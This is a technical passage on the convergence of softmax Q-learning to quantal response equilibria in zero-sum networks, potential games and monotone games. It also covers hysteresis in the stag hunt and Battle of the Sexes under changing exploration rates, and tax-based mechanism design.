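The factor Tₖ/αₖ is the earlier correction for agents with different learning rates. The derivative is

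dV/dt = Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − pₖ)·[rₖ(x) − rₖ(p)] − Σₖ wₖTₖJₖ.

The first sum contains all the payoffs, and it is zero. Leonardos and colleagues show this by converting the network into one where each pair's payoffs add up to a constant. A shorter proof uses the points p + s(x − p) on the straight line from p to x, where s runs from 0 to 1. The weighted total of the payoffs at each point is a quadratic function of s, because each payoff is a sum of products of two agents' strategies. The coefficient of s² is the first sum. Since the total is zero for all these s, all its coefficients are zero.

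What remains is dV/dt = −Σₖ wₖTₖJₖ. As Jₖ is at least KL(pₖ‖xₖ),

dV/dt ≤ −Σₖ αₖ·wₖ(Tₖ/αₖ) KL(pₖ‖xₖ) ≤ −α_min V,

where α_min is the smallest learning rate. So V is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every trajectory, and it falls at least as fast as e^(−α_min t). A second QRE would be a rest point where V is still falling, which is impossible, so p is unique. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, gives a direct proof of uniqueness that compares two QRE in the same way.

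The payoffs can thus make play rotate around the QRE, but they contribute nothing to V. All the convergence comes from the entropy terms.

### What it costs to get close to a Nash equilibrium

Leonardos and colleagues give the rate of convergence as the smallest exploration rate, but they measure time in units of T/α rounds. If time is measured in rounds, the bound is e^(−α_min t) for every T, which agrees with the earlier result for matching pennies.

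A low exploration rate still slows convergence, because agents that learn in discrete steps have to reduce α to avoid overshooting. The table shows the effect in Asymmetric Matching Pennies when both agents have the same T and α and update all their Q-values each round with the expected rewards. Each row uses the learning rate that returns play to the QRE fastest after a small disturbance.

| T | First agent plays heads | Second agent plays heads | Largest gain from switching | Best α | Rounds until 1% of the disturbance is left |
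|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.541 | 0.241 | 0.20 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.328 | 0.655 | 0.024 | 0.0028 | 3,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.333 | 0.666 | 0.0023 | 0.000028 | 330,000 |

Reducing T by a factor of ten cuts the agents' potential gain from switching strategies to about a tenth, but they need roughly a hundred times as many rounds to settle.

A modified update has a better guarantee. Ma studies agents that change their strategies by

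x(new) ∝ x^(1−ητ) exp(ηr),

which is the Q-learning step with exploration rate τ and learning rate α = ητ. The difference is that the agents are "optimistic". Each first takes a provisional step based on the latest rewards, and the actual step then uses the rewards that the provisional strategies would earn. This damps the rotation, so η can stay fixed as τ falls, and α has to shrink only in proportion to the exploration rate rather than to its square.

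Ma's theorem concerns zero-sum networks with states and a fixed number of stages H. After t steps, an agent can gain at most the sum of two terms by switching strategies. The first term shrinks like (1 − ητ)^(t/2), up to a polynomial factor, and the second is τH ln A, where A is the largest number of actions. Setting τ in proportion to ε brings the gain below ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. In Ma's simulations with three agents, two actions and five stages, lower values of τ led to smaller final gains from switching but slower convergence, roughly in line with the theorem.

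These agents know the payoffs and see one another's strategies. With bandit feedback, an agent learns only the payoff of the action it has just played, and the guarantees are much weaker. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that, in two-player zero-sum games, no uncoordinated learning rule can guarantee that play approaches an equilibrium faster than t^(−1/4). Average play can approach one at rate t^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds for play itself and 4 times as many for the average. An algorithm with strong regularisation, a large penalty on lopsided strategies, achieves the t^(−1/4) rate, but the penalty depends on the number of rounds, which must be known in advance.

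The theorem about the QRE is also useful for studying learners other than Q-learners. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) studies populations of agents that choose actions according to past regret. Over time, their average strategies come to follow the Q-learning dynamics with α = 1, so in weighted zero-sum networks they converge to the unique QRE. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an algorithm that penalises both low entropy and large changes of strategy reached the QRE of a small, turn-based counting game for two players.

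### When only one agent explores

The theorem requires every agent to explore. Leonardos and colleagues tested whether this is necessary, starting with Asymmetric Matching Pennies. Play circled the Nash equilibrium when neither agent explored, but converged when only the second agent did.

The proof shows why one exploring agent is enough for convergence here. If the first agent has T = 0, its entropy term disappears, and V falls only while the second agent is away from its rest-point strategy. But the second agent can stay at one strategy only if the payoff differences between its actions stay constant, which requires the first agent's strategy to stay constant too, so play can't keep circling.

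Oddly, exploration by the second agent changes the first agent's strategy and not its own, as long as its exploration rate T₂ is moderate. The first agent still has to be indifferent between heads and tails, so the second must play heads with probability 2/3. For the second agent to do so at exploration rate T₂, the first must play heads with probability

x = (4 − T₂ ln 2)/12.

This is 0.276 at T₂ = 1 and reaches zero at T₂ ≈ 5.77. At higher values of T₂, the first agent always plays tails, and the second agent's strategy moves towards an even split between heads and tails as T₂ increases. Leonardos and colleagues also found that one exploring agent was enough in two-agent rock-paper-scissors.

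### A network where some agents don't explore

In the second experiment, agents stand in a row and choose heads or tails. Each agent gains 1 if it matches the next agent and loses 1 if it differs. These payoffs are reversed for the previous agent. The dummy agent at the left end can only play heads, and the one at the right end can only play tails.

With three ordinary agents, the game has infinitely many Nash equilibria in which agents 1 and 3 play tails and agent 2 plays heads with any probability y. Agent 2 always earns 0, but its choice of y determines how the other two split a total of 2, with agent 1 getting 2(1 − y) and agent 3 getting 2y. With seven agents, the odd-numbered ones play tails and the even-numbered ones mix. Leonardos and colleagues describe the even-numbered agents as indifferent, but their probabilities of heads must not increase from left to right, or an odd-numbered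 agent between two of them would prefer heads.

Leonardos and colleagues simulated the seven-agent network 100 times for each of three settings:

| Who explores | Strategies over 100 runs | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Odd-numbered agents always play tails; even-numbered agents end at different mixtures | Differ between runs |
| Agents 1 to 3 | Agents 4 and 6 end at different mixtures | Differ for agents 3, 5 and 7 |
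| All seven | The same in every run | The same in every run |

They conclude that exploration by only some agents does not guarantee a unique outcome. This is correct, but the spread they report for agent 4 can't be permanent. The Lyapunov argument still implies that the exploring agents' strategies converge to unique values. Once agent 3 has settled, its softmax rule fixes the difference between its two payoffs, which depends only on agents 2 and 4. Agent 2 has also settled, so agent 4 must have the same strategy in every run. The remaining conditions imply that agents 4 and 6 should eventually play tails, while agents 5 and 7 can end up at many mixtures. The simulations may have stopped while agent 4's strategy was still slowly changing.

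When all agents explore, lowering T slowly to zero selects one of the many Nash equilibria. In a three-agent game where exploration rates fell to zero, agent 2 ended close to an even choice if it had explored enough, and agents 1 and 3 each earned about 1. The QRE condition explains this result when all three agents have the same T. As T falls, agents 1 and 3 play heads so rarely that the difference between agent 2's two payoffs shrinks much faster than T, so under the softmax rule agent 2 chooses almost evenly.

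### Games that are only nearly zero-sum

Few real conflicts are exactly zero-sum, and noise in the payoffs is enough to break the condition. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) examines how much of the theorem still holds without it. When one agent changes strategy while the others keep theirs, its gain may differ between two games. The paper defines the distance δ between the games as the largest such difference over all agents and strategies.

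Suppose a game is within δ of an unweighted zero-sum network with QRE p. In the derivative of the summed KL divergence, the payoff terms no longer cancel, but each of the N agents can add at most δ. The entropy terms remove at least T_min times the sum of the Jₖ, where T_min is the smallest exploration rate. The divergence must therefore fall whenever ΣJₖ is greater than Nδ/T_min, and in the long run

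KL(p‖x) ≤ Nδ/T_min.

Play may cycle or behave chaotically inside this neighbourhood instead of settling, but it can't leave permanently. The neighbourhood shrinks with more exploration and grows with more agents.

One can tighten the bound for small δ. Let dₖ be the amount of probability that agent k would have to move between actions to get from pₖ to xₖ. The extra payoff term for agent k is then at most δdₖ, which is small when the agent is near the QRE. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, gives Jₖ ≥ 4dₖ². Combining the two yields

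KL(p‖x) ≤ Nδ²/(4T_min²),

which is smaller than the original bound whenever δ < 4T_min. For three agents with δ = 1 and T = 0.75, the limit drops from 4 to 1.33. If the QRE is an even choice and all three agents deviate from it equally, the original bound allows each to play one action as rarely as 2% of the time, and the tighter one only 12%.

Hussain and colleagues simulated a chain of three agents at T = 0.75 and changed the payoffs to create five nearby games. Play settled close to the original QRE in all of them, though further away for larger δ. When they instead changed the payoffs at random every 50 steps, play never settled but stayed in a region around the QRE. The theorem covers this case too, because the bound on the derivative holds whenever the current game is within δ. In a network of ten agents, they ran 100 nearby games for a million steps each, and the final strategies again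 lay in a limited region around the QRE.

Applying the theorem to a network game requires a zero-sum network close to it. Hussain and colleagues find one by minimising the squared changes to the payoff matrices, subject to linear constraints that make the result zero-sum. Computers can solve this quadratic optimisation problem efficiently.

The method was tested on a conflict network, where each pair of agents competes for a prize and each action has a cost. If all agents value the prizes equally, the network is equivalent to a zero-sum one. In the three-agent example the valuations differ, and the network is within 7.2 of a zero-sum one. The original bound is then 21.6/T. At low exploration rates, this bound excludes almost nothing, and play in the simulations did not always settle. At higher rates, play stayed in a smaller neighbourhood of the zero-sum network's QRE.

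## Shared interests, and what happens when exploration is raised and lowered

In a zero-sum network, all the convergence comes from the entropy terms. When the agents' interests coincide, the payoffs also contribute to convergence, because an agent that improves its own position raises a quantity that all the agents share. This quantity never falls, so play cannot cycle.

### The entropy-adjusted potential

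In a weighted potential game, one function φ of the joint action records every agent's gain from switching. If agent k changes from action j to action i while the others keep to their actions a₋ₖ, its payoff changes by

uₖ(i, a₋ₖ) − uₖ(j, a₋ₖ) = wₖ[φ(i, a₋ₖ) − φ(j, a₋ₖ)],

where wₖ is a positive weight. Matching pennies has no such function, because the agents can take turns to improve their payoffs and end up where they began. Games in which everyone receives the same payoff have one, namely the payoff itself. Leonardos and Piliouras show that every coordination game with two agents and two actions each also has one.

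Their stag hunt has the following payoffs, which are the same for both agents:

| Own action | Payoff if other hunts stag | Payoff if other hunts hare | Potential if other hunts stag | Potential if other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hare | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The potential is higher when both agents hunt hare than when both hunt stag, even though each earns only half as much. This is because the potential measures how an agent's payoff changes when it alone switches, and an agent that does so loses 1.5 if both were hunting hare but only 1 if both were hunting stag.

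Let Φ(x) be the average of φ when the agents play the mixed strategies x. Adding each agent's entropy gives the entropy-adjusted potential,

Φᴴ(x) = Φ(x) + Σₖ (Tₖ/wₖ) H(xₖ).

Its derivative with respect to xₖᵢ is (rₖᵢ − Tₖ ln xₖᵢ)/wₖ, plus a term that is the same for all of agent k's actions and so has no effect. Along the Q-learning dynamics, therefore,

dΦᴴ/dt = Σₖ (αₖ/(wₖTₖ)) Var(rₖᵢ − Tₖ ln xₖᵢ),

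where each variance is taken over agent k's actions, weighted by its strategy. This is the free energy calculation for a single learner, with the sign reversed and one term per agent. It works for several learners here because in a potential game they all climb the same surface. (Leonardos and Piliouras absorb the weights into the agents' payoff sensitivities, but they divide by wₖ where they should multiply.)

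The sum is positive unless every variance is zero, which in the interior happens only at a QRE. Since Φᴴ is bounded, it converges, and play approaches a connected set of QRE from every interior starting point. The theorem holds for any number of agents and actions, and the agents may have different exploration and learning rates. If the QRE are isolated points, play settles at one of them. If they form a continuum, a theorem of Łojasiewicz on gradient flows of analytic functions rules out play drifting along it forever.

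Coucheney and colleagues had already proved convergence to QRE in potential games for their wider family of choice rules. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) uses the same potential, with one exploration rate for all agents, to obtain guarantees for a discrete-time learning method.

The learning rates do not appear in Φᴴ, so a QRE at a strict local maximum of Φᴴ is stable for any learning rates. In the game with two conformists and a contrarian, by contrast, a slow-learning contrarian was enough to destabilize the equilibrium and cause a cycle.

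But the theorem doesn't determine which QRE the agents reach. In the stag hunt at T = 0.3, Φᴴ has two local maxima. Each agent hunts stag with probability 0.948 at the first, where Φᴴ is 1.025, and with probability 0.007 at the second, where Φᴴ is 1.504. Between them is a saddle where Φᴴ is 0.992. Agents that start near the first maximum can't reach the second, because Φᴴ would have to decrease along the way.

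### A changing exploration rate

Raising T flattens this surface. The entropy terms favour choosing all actions with equal probability, and when they are large enough, only one maximum remains. A designer might therefore start with a high T and lower it as the agents learn, or raise it temporarily to help them leave a poor outcome. Either schedule makes T a function of time, which adds a term to the equation.

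Differentiating the softmax rule with a changing T gives

(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (1/T)[dQᵢ/dt − Σⱼ xⱼ dQⱼ/dt] − (T′/T²)(Qᵢ − Q̄),

where T′ is the rate of change of T. Since Qᵢ − Q̄ = T(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ), the last term equals

−(T′/T)(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ).

*An Evolutionary Model of Multi-agent Learning with a Varying Exploration Rate* (Kaisers, Tuyls and colleagues, 2009) derived this term. When T falls, the term raises the probability of actions the agent already plays often, even without new rewards.

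The extra term has the same form as the exploration term, so the two combine:

(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = (α/T)(rᵢ − r̄) − (α + T′/T)(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ).

If T falls exponentially at rate α, the second part vanishes. For example, an agent with α = 0.01 that halves its T every 69 rounds follows the replicator equation at ever greater speed, even though it is still exploring. If T falls at a rate faster than α, the second part changes sign and pushes the agent towards lopsided strategies. This always happens in the last 1/α rounds of a schedule that lowers T linearly to zero.

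Kaisers and colleagues tested a decreasing exploration rate T on simulated auctions in which a population of traders chose among three trading strategies. They followed 1,000 learning paths from random starting points. Without exploration, 25.1% of the paths ended at a pure strategy with a payoff of 78.51, and the rest ended at a mixture with a payoff of 97.27. When T started high and decreased, all the paths ended close to the better mixture, with a payoff of 97.25. Exploration led to the better outcome here, but the equation does not guarantee that it will in general.

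### Hysteresis in the stag hunt

If T changes slowly compared with α, the agents stay close to a QRE that moves as T changes. Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, call such a change adiabatic, a term from physics. Play follows a branch of QRE as long as the branch continues. If the branch ends in a saddle-node bifurcation, play jumps to another branch, and reversing the change in T may not bring it back, a dependence on the past called hysteresis.

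In the stag hunt with payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1.5, hunting stag earns 2.5y − 1.5 more than hunting hare if the other agent hunts stag with probability y. When both agents have the same T, the QRE therefore satisfy

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (2.5x − 1.5)/T.

Suppose that the agents start out hunting stag and that T rises slowly from near zero to 1 and then falls again. The equation gives the following path:

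| T | Probability of stag while T rises | Payoff | Probability of stag while T falls | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 3.00 | 0.000 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.948 | 2.80 | 0.007 | 1.49 |
| 0.36 | 0.852 | 2.46 | 0.017 | 1.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 1.45 | 0.064 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 1.45 | 0.347 | 1.45 |

The stag branch ends at T = 0.363. The agents still hunt stag 82% of the time at this exploration rate, but less than 2% of the time just above it. When T returns to its original value, their payoff is permanently half of what it was before.

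Leonardos and Piliouras simulated this game with two kinds of exploration schedule. In one, exploration starts low, rises to a peak and returns to zero. In the other, it starts high and falls to zero. The agents ended up hunting hare under every combination of the two schedules.

The QRE surface, which consists of the QRE for all pairs of exploration rates, shows why. At a QRE, the first agent hunts stag more than half the time only if stag gives it a higher expected payoff, which requires y > 0.6. The second agent then also hunts stag more than half the time, which by the same argument requires x > 0.6. So at every QRE, either both probabilities are above 0.6 or both are below 0.5. The surface therefore has two separate pieces, and play can move between them only by jumping.

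Raising and then lowering exploration can make the agents jump from stag to hare, but not back. A high enough T always ends the stag outcome, because it brings both agents' probabilities of hunting stag close to 0.5. Once each agent's Q-value for stag is below its Q-value for hare, both hunt stag less than half the time at any T, and stag then earns at least 0.25 less than hare. Stag's Q-value therefore stays below hare's under every later exploration schedule, fast or slow.

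One agent can cause the jump alone, but it has to explore much more. If the second agent hardly explores, it keeps hunting stag until the first agent's probability of hunting stag drops below 0.6. This happens when the first agent's exploration rate exceeds 1/ln 1.5 ≈ 2.47, nearly seven times the rate that is enough when both explore.

A short burst of exploration may have no lasting effect, because the Q-values need time to respond. Suppose both agents in the stag outcome suddenly raise T from almost zero to 1. Their probability of hunting stag drops to 0.731 at once, but the Q-value of stag is still 1 higher than that of hare. Under the differential equation, this gap takes 2.4/α rounds to close, which is 240 rounds when α = 0.01. Agents that go back to almost no exploration within that time return to hunting stag. After a longer burst, they end up hunting hare.

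### Battle of the Sexes: when each agent explores

In Battle of the Sexes, both agents want to choose the same action but disagree about which. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version, the first agent earns 1.5 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, while the second earns 1 and 2, respectively. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The outcome where both choose B is risk-dominant because the product of the agents' losses from deviating alone is larger there (1 × 2 = 2) than when both choose A (1.5 × 1 = 1.5).

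Let x and y be the probabilities with which the two agents choose A. The first agent prefers A if y > 0.4, and the second prefers A if x > 2/3. The argument used for the stag hunt now leaves three regions where QRE can lie:

| First agent's probability of A | Second agent's probability of A | Pure equilibrium in this region |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Below 0.4 | Both choose B |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | Between 0.4 and 1/2 | None |
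| Above 2/3 | Above 1/2 | Both choose A |

These regions touch at their corners, so the QRE surface is connected. Slow changes in exploration can therefore move play from one pure equilibrium to the other without a jump. The corner between the first two regions is a QRE when the second agent's exploration rate is 0.5/ln 1.5 ≈ 1.233. The other corner is a QRE when the first agent's rate is 0.25/ln 2 ≈ 0.361.

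Suppose both agents have reached T = 2, where the only QRE is x = 0.513 and y = 0.443. What happens next depends on the order in which they reduce exploration:

| Who reduces exploration | Final outcome | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, then second | Both choose A | 1.5 | 1 |
| Second agent, then first | Both choose B | 1 | 2 |
| Both together | Both choose B | 1 | 2 |

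In this game, the agent that stops exploring first gets its preferred outcome. If the first agent lowers its exploration while the second still chooses almost evenly, the first does better by playing A. By the time the second agent stops exploring, the first always plays A, so the second does best to play A too. When both lower their exploration together, play passes through the corner at T = 1.233 into the region that leads to B.

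Leonardos and Piliouras kept the first agent's schedule the same across their simulations and found that the outcome changed with the second agent's. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) also uses Battle of the Sexes to show how QRE appear and disappear when the two agents' parameters vary separately.

Leonardos and Piliouras's proof shows that the surface is disconnected when both agents have the same best action against an opponent that chooses evenly. In the stag hunt both would hunt hare, whereas in Battle of the Sexes the first agent would choose A and the second B. They describe the condition as aligned interests, in the sense that both agents earn more at the same pure equilibrium. This isn't quite right, because adding a constant to one column of an agent's payoff matrix can change which equilibrium that agent prefers but leaves the dynamics and the surface unchanged.

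### Unlimited gains and losses

Temporary exploration halved the agents' payoff in the stag hunt. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that the losses or gains from such exploration can be arbitrarily large. For every number M, there is a potential game in which agents that keep their exploration low end up earning at least M times as much as agents that explore heavily before they stop, and another in which the reverse is true. Both results hold for a range of starting points, even if only one of the agents explores heavily.

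The proof uses two games:

| Game | First action, by the other's action | Second action, by the other's action | Payoff if both play first | Payoff if both play second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration causes a loss | 2M, 0 | 2M − 1, 2 | 2M | 2 |
| Exploration causes a gain | 2M, 1.5 | 2M − 1, 2 | 2M | 2 |

In the first game, the second action is risk-dominant. Agents that start near the first equilibrium keep earning 2M if they explore little, but heavy exploration moves them to the second equilibrium, where they earn 2. In the second game, the first action is risk-dominant, so agents that start near the equilibrium with a payoff of 2 move to the one with 2M.

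M does not affect learning in either game because it appears in both entries of the first column and so cancels out of every payoff difference. In the first game, the first action has an advantage of 3y − 2 for every M, as in the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3. The jump therefore occurs at the same exploration rate, 0.321, however much the agents stand to lose. In the second game, it occurs at 0.161.

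The 2M at stake doesn't affect the agents' learning, because they learn only from payoff differences between their own actions, and the 2M depends on what the other agent does. The theorem therefore shows more about how little risk dominance has to do with payoffs than about how badly exploration can disturb learning. A designer who knows the payoff table can also use the theorem to check in advance, at least in these small games, whether a period of exploration will help.

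### Games with ten actions

The QRE surface cannot be drawn for games with more actions, but Leonardos and Piliouras plotted slices of Φᴴ for random two-player potential games with up to 1,000 actions per agent. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the slices had many peaks at T = 0. At T = 0.5 they had a single peak, at or near the point where each agent chooses all its actions with equal probability.

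They then simulated learning in a game with ten actions per agent and potential values of up to 10. Each of the 100 starting points was close to a different pair of actions. Exploration rose from a low level to a peak and fell back to zero. Before the rise, the agents settled at many different local maxima. At the peak, they all chose almost evenly among their actions, and afterwards every run ended at the global maximum, with a potential of 10.

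This success depended on the exploration schedule. In a second experiment, where one agent explored less, all 100 runs again ended at a single point, but its potential was 9.561, and even runs that started next to the global maximum ended there. In another game, where the agents earned something only if they chose the same action, strong exploration led to the best outcome, while weaker exploration led to an average of 8.559 instead of 10.

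Exploration thus removed the influence of the starting point in the ten-action potential game but did not guarantee the best outcome. The printed potential matrix suggests why. The potential is highest when both agents play their tenth action. Against a partner that chooses evenly, however, the tenth action has an average potential of 6.0 for the first agent and 5.5 for the second, while each has another action that averages 6.2. When exploration is lowered and the agents start to move away from choosing evenly, they therefore do not at first move towards the best pair.

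### Taxes and tumours

If temporary changes in exploration rates can select an equilibrium, a designer could make them on purpose. They usually can't set people's exploration rates directly, but Wolpert and colleagues point out that a tax can have the same effect. Since only the ratio of payoffs to the exploration rate T matters, a flat tax that leaves an agent with a share 1 − s of its payoffs changes its QRE strategy as if T had risen to T/(1 − s), but doesn't change the game's Nash equilibria.

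For Q-learners, a tax matches a change in T exactly only at rest points. A change in T alters choices immediately, whereas a tax changes the rewards, and the Q-values take on the order of 1/α rounds to adjust. The dynamics under taxes therefore lack the extra term containing T′.

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* gives an example of what it calls a hysteresis mechanism. Two players earn 10 and 2 respectively if both choose their first action, 5 and 4 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Without taxes, both have an exploration rate of 1. A constant 50% tax on the second player raises its effective exploration rate to 2. The first player's tax rises from 0 to 80% and then returns to 0. The first player chooses its first action about 5% of the time at the start and 99.7% of the time at the end.

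Solving the QRE equations shows that a peak tax just above 34% would have been enough, although the change would be slow so close to the bifurcation. The solutions also show that the first player's pre-tax payoff rises from 4.18 to 7.28, while the second player's falls from 3.30 to 1.46. The mechanism therefore improves the total, which is the paper's criterion, but leaves the second player worse off.

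In coordination games with a disconnected QRE surface, the mechanism can only lead to the risk-dominant outcome. If the other outcome is better, raising exploration far enough to cause a jump leaves the players at the worse one. When the surface is connected, as in Battle of the Sexes, the designer can select either outcome by choosing the order of the changes in exploration.

A second kind of mechanism keeps exploration high permanently. In one of the paper's examples, the best Nash equilibrium yields a total payoff of just over 1. The best pair of actions yields 2, but one player would gain by switching actions. If that player chooses evenly between its two actions while the other hardly explores, the total is about 1.5. The paper shows that this approach can beat the best Nash equilibrium in any two-action coordination game where neither pure equilibrium has the highest total payoff. The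 gain lasts only while the designer can keep the player from learning to choose better.

Wolpert and colleagues instead look for a path of tax changes in which every small step benefits both players. They compare three ways of choosing the steps. Under "anarchy" each player adjusts its own rate, under "socialism" a regulator maximises the total payoff, and under a "market" the players bargain. In their example, anarchy always did worst. The market did best if near-term payoffs mattered most, and socialism did best otherwise. Since these procedures evaluate only the next step, they can miss paths on which one player loses at first and gains later. Wolpert and colleagues suggest compensating that player through a bond that both repay at the end.

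*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* proposes using its mechanisms to move a tumour into a more treatable state. It relies on the model in *Critical transitions in a game theoretic model of tumour metabolism* (Kianercy, Veltri and Pienta, 2014), which treats oxygenated cells and cells short of oxygen as two populations that choose between glucose and lactate as energy sources. The model has several stable states, abrupt transitions between them, and a mutation rate that takes the place of exploration. The medical application is still only an idea, and the proposal doesn't specify a drug that would change the mutation rate in the required way. If a treatment pushed the tumour past a bifurcation in the wrong direction, the change could be hard to reverse.

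### Turning a game into a potential game

All these methods change how much the agents explore or how strongly they respond to their payoffs. Another approach is to replace the payoffs. *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (Lakheshar and Rezagholi, 2026) starts from an arbitrary game and builds a nearby one in which all agents receive the same reward, which makes it a potential game.

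The algorithm draws an arrow from one joint action to another if a single agent can make the change without losing payoff, and labels the arrow with that agent's gain. If several joint actions lie on a loop of arrows, the algorithm merges them into a group and gives them the same potential. This removes all loops, so the algorithm can order the groups so that every arrow between them points forwards. A group without incoming arrows gets a potential of 0. For every other group, the algorithm adds each incoming arrow's gain to the potential at its origin and takes the largest result. Each joint action's potential then becomes the reward that every agent receives for it.

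In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, mutual cooperation has no incoming arrows and gets 0. An agent who defects alone gains 2, so the two outcomes with one defector get 2. The remaining cooperator then gains 1 by defecting, so mutual defection gets 3. The outcome that was worst for the agents jointly therefore has the highest payoff in the new game. This is deliberate, since the method preserves the direction of the agents' incentives. Strict Nash equilibria of the original game remain equilibria, and an action that was always worse than another can't be part of a pure equilibrium in the new game. Earlier methods by Candogan and colleagues stay closer to the original payoffs but can reverse some incentives.

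In matching pennies, all four outcomes lie on a loop, so the new reward is always 0 and there is nothing to learn. Lakheshar and Rezagholi give a similar example, where the agents' total payoff can fall by (h − 1)/(2 + 2h) for a payoff parameter h > 1. This loss is always less than 1/2, although they write that it can be arbitrarily large.

They tested the method on 1,000 random two-player games with ten actions each and 1,000 three-player games with four actions each. The agents followed the replicator equation, without exploration.

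| Games | New game converged | Original game converged | Average reward after learning in the new game | Average reward after learning in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, ten actions | 96.6% | 8.6% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Three players, four actions | 90.6% | 11.8% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The rewards in the table are those of the original game, so the method lowered the agents' average payoff by 1% to 4%. The difference in convergence is probably smaller than it looks, because each simulation of an original game ran no longer than the new game had needed to settle, and some that hadn't settled by then might have done so later.

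Softmax Q-learners should benefit as well. Since all agents receive the same reward, the new game is an exact potential game, and the theorem about Φᴴ guarantees convergence at any positive exploration rates. However, someone must control the agents' rewards and know the whole payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. Lakheshar and Rezagholi suggest using the new rewards only for an initial period and then switching back to the original ones. The agents would then start the original game with their play already shaped by their common interests, but the guarantee of convergence would end with the switch.

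## How much exploration guarantees convergence in any game

Most games are neither zero-sum networks nor potential games, and Q-learners cycle in some of them, including two discussed earlier, the ring game and the game with two conformists and a contrarian. In both, play settles once the exploration rate is high enough. The same is true of every finite game, because agents that explore more react less to what the others do, and play settles when these reactions are weak enough.

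### Monotone games

Suppose that the agents' strategies change from y to x, so that their reward vectors change from rₖ(y) to rₖ(x). A game is monotone if there are positive weights wₖ with

Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ)·[rₖ(x) − rₖ(y)] ≤ 0 for all x and y.

A game is strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever x and y differ. Roughly, when agents move towards certain actions, those actions become less rewarding compared with the ones they left. The stag hunt isn't monotone. If both agents switch from hare to stag in the version with payoffs of 4, 1 and 3, the reward for stag rises from 1 to 4 while the reward for hare stays at 3, so the sum is positive.

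The convergence proof for zero-sum networks showed that the sum is always zero in those games. *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* treats monotone games as a wider class that also includes potential games with a concave potential, but for networks of two-player games with finitely many actions, the class is hardly any wider. If only two agents change strategy, every term in the sum is a product of their two changes, so reversing one change reverses the sign of the sum. Since the sum can never be positive in a monotone game, it must always be zero, and the payoff differences are then those of a zero-sum network. For the same reason, a finite game has a concave potential only if no agent's payoff differences depend on what the others do. The convergence theorem for potential games therefore needs its own proof.

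As in the zero-sum proof, exploration adds −Σₖ wₖTₖJₖ to the sum in the entropy-adjusted game, where Jₖ = (xₖ − yₖ)·(ln xₖ − ln yₖ). Any positive exploration rates therefore make a monotone game strictly monotone. In other games the payoff terms can be positive, but they are bounded so that a high enough T outweighs them.

### The condition for any game

The influence bound δ is the largest change that one opponent can cause in the reward of any action by switching its own action. Let dₖ be the amount of probability that agent k moves between its actions when its strategy changes from yₖ to xₖ. If opponent l moves dₗ, the expected reward of each of agent k's actions changes by at most δdₗ, and all the opponents together change it by at most δ Σₗ dₗ. Agent k takes dₖ away from some actions and adds it to others, so its term in the sum is at most 2δdₖ Σₗ dₗ. Adding the terms of all N agents,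 with equal weights, gives

Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)·[rₖ(x) − rₖ(y)] ≤ 2δ(N − 1) Σₖ dₖ²,

because 2dₖdₗ is never more than dₖ² + dₗ². Pinsker's inequality gives TₖJₖ ≥ 4Tₖdₖ². The adjusted game is therefore strictly monotone if every agent has

Tₖ > δ(N − 1)/2.

*Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics* uses Melo's result on the uniqueness of QRE to derive the condition Tₖ > δ(N − 1), a threshold twice as high. The extra factor of 2 comes from measuring a change in an opponent's strategy by the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities, which counts probability shifted between actions twice, once as a decrease and once as an increase.

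Convergence then follows from the Lyapunov function used for zero-sum networks. If p is a QRE and V = Σₖ (Tₖ/αₖ) KL(pₖ‖xₖ), then dV/dt equals the monotonicity sum of the adjusted game with y = p. This sum is negative everywhere except at p, so p is the only QRE and play approaches it from every interior starting point. If θ is the ratio of δ(N − 1)/2 to the smallest exploration rate, V falls at least as fast as e^(−α_min(1 − θ)t). When the smallest exploration rate is twice the threshold, this guaranteed rate is half the rate in a zero-sum network. The learning rates affect the speed of convergence but not the threshold, so the guarantee holds even when agents learn at very different speeds.

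If δ stays the same, the required T grows in proportion to the number of agents. This fits with simulations in which chaos became more common as players were added. It also makes the guarantee almost useless in large games, because agents would have to choose nearly at random to meet it.

### Counting neighbours instead of agents

In a network, an agent's rewards depend only on its neighbours. Hussain and colleagues use this to derive three conditions, each of which guarantees a unique QRE and convergence to it.

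| Condition | T must exceed | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | δₖ × number of neighbours of agent k | Any payoffs |
| Neighbourhood | ½σ × largest number of neighbours of any agent | Networks of two-player games |
| Eigenvalue | ½σ × largest eigenvalue of G | Networks with the same two-player game on every link |

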